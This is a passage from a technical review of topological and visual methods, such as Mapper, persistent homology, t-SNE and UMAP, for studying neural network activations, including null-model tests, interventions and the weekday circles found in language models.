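To test the shape itself, the researcher compares the activations with a Gaussian cloud that has the same number of points, mean and covariance, but no clusters or arms beyond those that chance produces. The researcher runs the whole procedure on this cloud, including the choice of ε. If it produces as many forks as the activations do, and they are as long, the real forks are weak evidence of structure. The norms of Gaussian vectors with equal variance in 512 directions vary by only about 3 per cent, so rescaling the Gaussian vectors to have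 the norms of the real ones makes the comparison fairer.

Another null model tests for the norm artefact by pairing the direction of each activation vector with the norm of a random vector from the same class. This keeps each class's directions and norms but breaks the link between them. If the fork remains, it doesn't require the directions to change as the responses get stronger. In the 60-degree example, the fork would remain because the shuffled points would still lie along the same two lines.

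The next test uses an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. It receives the same images, so any forks in its graph come from the images and the architecture, not from learning. For example, photographs of aeroplanes may separate from those of frogs just because one set is mostly blue and the other mostly green. If a fork is as clear in several untrained networks as in the trained one, it can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

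### New inputs and interventions

A researcher can test whether a fork holds for new data by placing held-out images on the original graph. Each image goes into intervals according to its norm, and then into a cluster if it lies within ε of one of the cluster's core points. For a horse–deer fork, new deer images with high norms should fall in the deer arm. If many of them land in the horse arm or outside every cluster, the fork reflects the original sample more than the network. This test matters for Purvine and colleagues' CIFAR-10 graphs, which were built from images the network had trained on.

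The final test intervenes on the model, because all the earlier tests could succeed even if later layers did not use the difference between the arms. A researcher can subtract the average activation of the horse arm from that of the deer arm to get a vector u. In new photographs of horses, they replace the activation x at each position showing the animal with x + tu, then run the remaining layers while increasing t from 0 to 1. If the probability of "deer" rises no more than it does with random vectors of the same length as u, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the difference.

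A positive result would show that u affects the output, but not that the fork was needed to find u. An obvious comparison is the average of all deer activations minus the average of all horse activations. If that difference works as well as u, Mapper has added little.

Researchers can also test what the mixed centre means by multiplying activation vectors by a number c between 0 and 1, which moves them towards the centre without changing their direction. If the last step of a network multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix W, with no biases, the class scores for cx are cWx, so the highest-scoring class stays the same and only the confidence changes. Such a network could classify every image in the mixed centre correctly. If shrinking the vectors rarely changes the answers of a real network, its branching nodes are not places where the predicted class is ambiguous.

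### Which checks have researchers run?

Several published studies include a version of at least one of these checks, though often for a different purpose or a different kind of summary.

| Check | Published version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | Rathore and colleagues: three overlaps and two choices of ε | Each InceptionV1 fork or loop presented at one setting |
| Resampled inputs | Purvine and colleagues: one random position or all positions per image | Similar branching |
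| Training seeds | Purvine and colleagues: 100 networks | Similar distances between persistence diagrams, but Mapper not tested |
| Random lens | Rair and colleagues: two random directions | Purity similar to that of other lenses |
| Shuffled groups | Liu and colleagues: 10,000 random groups of seven images | No group met the conditions that the mislabelled cars met |
| Gaussian cloud | Malhotra and colleagues: persistent homology of random points | Entropy close to that of the real activations |
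| Less-trained network | Rair and colleagues: the language model before fine-tuning | Classes mixed in many scattered pieces |
| Held-out inputs | Rair and colleagues: graphs of test tweets | Almost all components had a single predicted label |
| Intervention on inputs | Carter and colleagues: baseball patches on photographs, guided by an activation atlas | Intended answer about two times in five |

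Purvine and colleagues also added noise to the images and tried four ImageNet networks. These checks support the general pattern of class-aligned branches in late layers, but they don't separate changes in the direction of the activation vectors from the effect of their length. Neither Purvine and colleagues nor Rathore and colleagues report Mapper graphs of untrained networks or Gaussian clouds.

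There is even less causal evidence. Neither team changed activations along a fork and measured the network's output. Adding noise to every pixel changes the input, but it doesn't target the difference between a fork's two arms. Carter and colleagues' patches did target such a difference, but their predictions came from an atlas rather than a Mapper graph. Jiang and colleagues steered activations directly, but they used persistent homology only to select similar questions, so their results don't show that a branch or loop affects the output.

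## What topological summaries show that scatter maps miss

Scatter maps are quick to make and most researchers know how to read them, so Mapper and persistent homology are worth the extra work only if they show something true about the activations that a scatter map doesn't show. Three teams have drawn both Mapper graphs and scatter maps from the same activation vectors, so the two can be compared directly.

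### Six pronouns in three pictures

Yan and colleagues looked at the words "my", "your", "our", "her", "his" and "their" in layer 4 of their fine-tuned BERT. PCA puts them in two groups, one mixing "my", "your" and "our" and the other mixing "her", "his" and "their". UMAP splits the six words into five clusters that barely overlap. The Mapper graph has a single connected component that branches into separate nodes for each word.

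All three pictures could be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. PCA keeps only two of 768 dimensions, so words can overlap in its plot even if they are well separated in the other dimensions. UMAP shows that each word's nearest neighbours are mostly other instances of the same word, but not how wide the gaps between words are. Mapper shows that DBSCAN could bridge those gaps at its chosen radius, at least for some range of norms.

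For example, suppose neighbouring uses of the same word are 3 apart, and the gap between two words is 5 for short vectors and 8 for long ones. UMAP would probably draw two islands, because every point's nearest neighbours are uses of its own word. Mapper with the norm as the lens and a radius of 6 would draw a fork. The single component in the Mapper graph therefore shows only that the pronouns connect at the radius used. The ratio suggested earlier for comparing layers, the radius at which two groups join divided by the spacing inside them, would show how close the words are.

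### How t-SNE and UMAP distort a point cloud

Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions. Four points can all be the same distance apart in three dimensions, but not on a flat page. The best flat drawing is a square, whose diagonals are 41 per cent longer than its sides. In a layer with 512 dimensions, ten classes could all be equally far apart, but any scatter map would show some pairs as closer than others.

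Much of the quantitative evidence comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found extensive distortion in such plots and called them counter-productive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this conclusion rested on inadequate measures of quality. They measured how well the plots keep neighbours and classes together, and concluded that the plots can provide useful biological information.

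The two teams agree that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but they disagree about whether the resulting maps are still useful. A scatter map is a reasonable way to see which inputs produce similar activations in a layer, but a poor way to judge whether two classes touch, because that depends on the width of the gap between them.

t-SNE is especially unreliable about gaps. Earlier theory had shown that it preserves round, well-separated clusters, so it is good at showing clusters that exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are separated by an arbitrarily small amount. In one of its examples, the points are all nearly the same distance apart, but the plot shows two distinct clusters.

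Suppose two groups of 50 points have distances of 100 between all points in the same group and 101 between all points in different groups. t-SNE adjusts the width of each point's neighbourhood until the effective number of neighbours matches the perplexity. With a perplexity of 50, each point assigns 99.7 per cent of its neighbour probability to its own group. The percentage would be the same if the distance between groups were 1,000, so t-SNE cannot draw the two cases differently.

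The same work shows that moving a single point can disrupt the clusters in a plot. A 2019 tutorial, *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, warns that the number of clusters can also change greatly with the perplexity, and that t-SNE may hide connections between groups.

*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that the positions and sizes of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots don't necessarily reflect the original data. It also describes a trade-off between methods that separate clusters well and methods that preserve large distances. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists further faults of both t-SNE and UMAP, such as losing differences in density and showing paths that don't exist in the data.

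In maps of activations, false connections matter as much as false gaps. A strand of points between a cluster of deer and a cluster of horses might suggest that the network represents a gradual change from one animal to the other, but the strand could come from the layout alone. The opposite error is tearing, where the map separates close neighbours. Tearing is sometimes unavoidable, since the surface of a sphere can't be laid flat without either separating some neighbours or pressing distant points together.

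### The leg–face fork in PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Rathore and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using the leg–face fork in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1. They highlighted the fork's activation vectors in a t-SNE map with perplexity 50 and in a UMAP map with 20 neighbours. In both maps, the points are scattered across the whole picture, with no visible fork.

They also made three PCA plots. The first, of the fork's points alone, shows the two arms pointing in different directions. The second, of all 300,000 vectors, shows no branches or clusters. The third, of the roughly 86,000 surrounding vectors described earlier, shows the fork's points apart from the others.

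These plots are weak evidence that the global maps missed a real fork. A small fork barely affects the PCA directions for the whole cloud, so even a real one would probably be invisible in those maps.

PCA of selected points has the opposite bias. Suppose two groups of equal size each have a standard deviation of 1 in all 512 directions, and their averages are 6 apart. The variance is 1 + 6²/4 = 10 along the line joining the averages and 1 in every other direction, so the first principal component follows that line and the plot shows two separate groups. Any two clusters with averages that far apart would look separate, whether or not a branching node connects them. A fork also needs points that join its arms, and seeing the arms separate in a plot isn't evidence that those points exist.

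The box around the fork contains 29 per cent of the layer, even though a vector falls outside it if just one of its 512 entries is outside the fork's range. If the units varied independently, the fork's range would have to include about 99.8 per cent of each unit's values for the box to hold this many vectors. The units aren't independent, but the fork's points evidently cover a large part of the cloud, so the 86,000 surrounding vectors are not close neighbours of the fork in any ordinary sense.

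The points may be scattered in the t-SNE and UMAP maps because the maps split up a compact group, or because the group was never compact. DBSCAN can chain together vectors that are far apart, and it considers only neighbours within a slice, while t-SNE and UMAP also use neighbours outside it. A vector's nearest neighbours in the whole layer could therefore be unrelated to the fork.

To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could find each fork point's 50 nearest neighbours among all 300,000 vectors and count how many belong to the fork. If most do, t-SNE and UMAP separated points that are close together in the original space. If few do, the scattering is accurate, and the fork exists only within slices of similar norm. Trying other settings would also help, because t-SNE with a perplexity of 50 considers far fewer neighbours than the 381 vectors in the branching node.

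A fairer PCA test would use half of the images to find the fork and define a region around its arms and branching node. The researcher would then plot the vectors from the other half that fall in this region. Neither Mapper nor DBSCAN would have selected these points for being close together. If they still formed two dense arms with a bridge between them, the case for the fork would be much stronger.

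Mapper has an advantage over the activation atlas that doesn't depend on this fork. The atlas averages vectors that are close together in a two-dimensional layout, so a torn or crowded layout can combine vectors that have little in common. As Rathore and colleagues point out, Mapper averages clusters found in the original space. Those averages can still mislead when a cluster is a long chain, but they don't include layout errors.

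### One offensive class or many regions?

Rair and colleagues compared UMAP and Mapper on their fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large. UMAP places the offensive tweets in one compact cluster, while the Mapper graph shows them in many distinct but connected regions, interwoven with non-offensive ones. Rair and colleagues conclude that UMAP flattens the structure and that Mapper shows it more faithfully.

The reverse seems more likely, at least for large gaps. UMAP is known to exaggerate the differences between clusters, so when it draws a class as one island, this is fairly good evidence that no wide gap runs through the class.

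Rair and colleagues' own measurements of other models support the same conclusion. They report silhouette scores, defined as (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. For unanimous tweets, the average score was 0.78 in BERT-Base and 0.80 in DeBERTa-Base. A tweet with a score of 0.78 is about 4.5 times closer to its own class than to the other. Large gaps within a class are therefore unlikely, although the non-offensive majority dominates the average and the offensive class could be less compact.

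The many regions in the Mapper graph could instead come from the clustering. If Rair and colleagues kept HDBSCAN's default, which never leaves a whole slice as one cluster, Mapper would have split even a uniform class. Running Mapper on a Gaussian cloud matched to the offensive tweets would test this. If the cloud also split into many regions, the regions in the real graph wouldn't be evidence of anything the model learned.

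Single-linkage clustering of the offensive tweets provides a second check that doesn't need Mapper or UMAP. It gives the distance at which each group joins the rest. If the class has several regions, a few sizeable groups should remain separate until the distance is well above the usual spacing between neighbours. If it is one clump, nearly all the tweets should join at about the same distance, leaving only a few outliers.

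Rair and colleagues also argue that distances become unreliable in high dimensions and that topological tools avoid this by using connectivity. However, Mapper gets its connectivity from clustering, and they cluster by cosine distances between the same vectors, so if those distances are misleading, the Mapper graph will be too.

### What Mapper leaves out

Mapper discards most of the information about distance. The graph would look the same whether two components were separated by slightly more than DBSCAN's radius or by ten times that radius.

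Readers also see the graph as a two-dimensional drawing. *TopoAlign*, by Yan and colleagues, gives the usual formula for the layout. A program chooses the positions p of the nodes to minimise

Σ (‖pᵤ − pᵥ‖ − ℓ)² + Σ k / ‖pᵤ − pᵥ‖,

where the first sum runs over pairs of nodes joined by an edge and the second over all pairs. Every edge has the same preferred length ℓ, and all nodes repel each other with the same strength k. The distances between clusters in the original space don't appear in the formula at all. One of the five experts who tried *TopoAlign* nevertheless began by reading nearby nodes as similar clusters.

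*Explainable Mapper* offers an alternative layout that places each node at the average position of its points in a scatter map. Some experts preferred this layout because they could relate it to a familiar picture. But it can crowd the nodes together, and it inherits the scatter map's distortions. Using UMAP as the lens is riskier, because it can create false gaps in the graph itself.

### Simpler graphs and trees

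Other methods might find the same branches with fewer choices. For example, joining every pair of points up to 1.5 apart in the ten-point letter Y from earlier gives a graph with nine edges, in which the point (0,3) has three neighbours and every other point has one or two. The point with three neighbours is the fork, and this method finds it without a lens or intervals. The fork appears at the same joining distances as in Mapper with the height lens.

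A neighbour graph of thousands of points is too tangled to read unless it is simplified. According to *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data*, a 2026 paper, the standard approach in single-cell genomics is to reduce the data with PCA, link each cell to its nearest neighbours, and group the cells with Leiden clustering. Leiden looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. PAGA, which Wolf and colleagues developed for the same field, then draws one node per group and joins two groups if they share more links than expected by chance.

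A PAGA graph resembles a Mapper graph but requires fewer settings. Apart from the distance measure, the main ones are the number of neighbours, the coarseness of the groups and the threshold for drawing an edge. Mapper with DBSCAN requires a lens, the number of intervals, their overlap, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. PAGA also records how strongly two groups are connected, based on links in the whole cloud and not just in one slice.

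Single-linkage hierarchical clustering needs even fewer choices, since it requires only a distance measure. Its minimum spanning tree for the ten points consists of the nine edges of the Y. However, a tree can't contain a loop, and in noisy data it has many small, meaningless side branches.

Mapper adds a lens to what these methods do. The norm lens sorts groups by response strength, which PAGA doesn't do. This is useful for studying response strength, but if the question is only whether deer and horses are connected, the lens is another possible source of error, because the fork may be an effect of vector length.

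Rair and colleagues call for comparisons with other kinds of graph. A good test would run Mapper, PAGA and single linkage on the same activations, with artificial forks and loops added at known places. It would try the same number of settings for each method, and score each on both the structures it found and the ones it reported that weren't there.

Damrich and colleagues ran a test of this kind for loops, using noisy circles. The scatter maps did better than persistent homology with straight-line distances, but persistent homology with spectral distances recovered the loop. The choice of distance therefore mattered more than the choice between a map and a barcode.

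Researchers may want to use Mapper graphs and scatter maps together, as Yan and colleagues suggest in *Explainable Mapper*. In 13 of the 26 cases in their expert study, something in the Mapper graph led the expert to the region they examined, and in 6 it was the scatter map. The experts already knew PCA and UMAP but not Mapper, so the study can't show which view is more useful to someone experienced with both.

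### Weekdays and months in language models

The best-known loops in language model activations are the circles formed by weekdays and by months, and they are a good test of what topology adds. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using clustering and PCA, without Mapper or persistent homology.

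Engels and colleagues started with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a feature such as the day of the week takes up a plane, the dictionary is likely to contain many similar directions that together cover the plane. They therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activations using only its directions and looked at the result with PCA. In one of the groups for GPT-2, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order.

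They also tested whether each candidate was really two-dimensional. The first test looks for a rotation that splits the feature into two independent coordinates. The second checks whether most points fall in a narrow band, which would suggest a mixture of simpler features that don't occur together. On both tests, the weekday points showed stronger evidence of being two-dimensional than typical groups did. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the claim that the models use the circles in calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

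Persistent homology would not replace these tests. Suppose a model has two unrelated yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 or −1. The activations form four clusters at the corners of a square, and persistent homology finds a loop with birth 2 and death 2.83. The loop is real, but it comes from two independent features rather than a circular one. The first of Engels and colleagues' tests would detect that independence.

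It might not find the weekday circle in the original activations either. Differences between sentences add variation in many other directions, which can hide a loop. The autoencoder removes much of this variation, after which a PCA plot also shows the circle. Mapper with the norm lens would do no better if all seven days had similar norms, since they would fall in the same slice. A lens that runs across the circle would work, but choosing it requires first finding the plane the circle lies in.

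Persistent homology can distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate groups. Points spread densely around a circle of radius 1 give a loop that is born near 0 and dies at about 1.73, with no long bars in dimension 0. Seven tight clusters spaced evenly around the same circle give a loop that is born at 0.87 and dies at 1.95, along with six bars in dimension 0 that last until 0.87. Both diagrams have one prominent loop, but its birth scale and the dimension-0 bars are very different.

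*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this distinction by other means. Previous work had drawn the ring by fitting a smooth curve through the average activation for each day, which makes the ring continuous by construction. Gupta and colleagues moved the activation of a weekday word around this curve in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day's average and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output.

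They then looked for anything that might lie between the days on the ring. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as adding an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy". Almost all the variation with clock time was perpendicular to the plane of the ring. Moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it in an off-ring direction associated with time of day changed the prediction by one to two hours.

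Activations from nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday also left gaps between the days, forming seven clusters. This is less surprising than the other results because each vector came from one of seven words. Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences about uncertain days, such as a flight that usually leaves on Monday but sometimes on Tuesday, and took the activation at the final full stop. Uncertainty mainly moved the activation towards or away from the centre rather than between the days.

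This is good evidence against a continuous weekday ring in the early layers of the models studied. It doesn't contradict the finding that models use the circle in arithmetic, since seven separate states arranged in a circle would be enough for that.

Even the circular arrangement may reflect language more than the particular network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry produces a circle in simple word-embedding models, which represent each word as a single vector. The circle remains even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months. For months and weekdays, a simple word-embedding model is a better baseline than an untrained network because it shows which loops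 come from word statistics alone.

### Which tool for which question

| Question | Suitable tool | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the layer treat as similar? | Nearest neighbours in the original space, with t-SNE or UMAP for an overview | Whether the same groups appear at several settings |
| Is there a loop? | Persistent homology, after removing unrelated variation | The birth scale and the dimension-0 bars, in case the loop is a ring of separate groups |
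| Do two classes touch? | Single linkage: the distance at which they join, divided by the usual spacing within each class | Whether the bridge consists of one or two stray inputs |
| How far apart are two classes? | Distances between activation vectors in the original space | The spread within each class and the scale of the layer |
| Which inputs lie between two classes? | Paths through a neighbour graph, or Mapper nodes with mixed labels | Whether the mixed inputs just have short vectors |
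| Do groups separate as the response gets stronger? | Mapper with the norm as the lens | Whether the fork remains with cosine distance |
| Does the network use the difference? | Changing the activations and observing the output | Whether random changes of the same size have the same effect |
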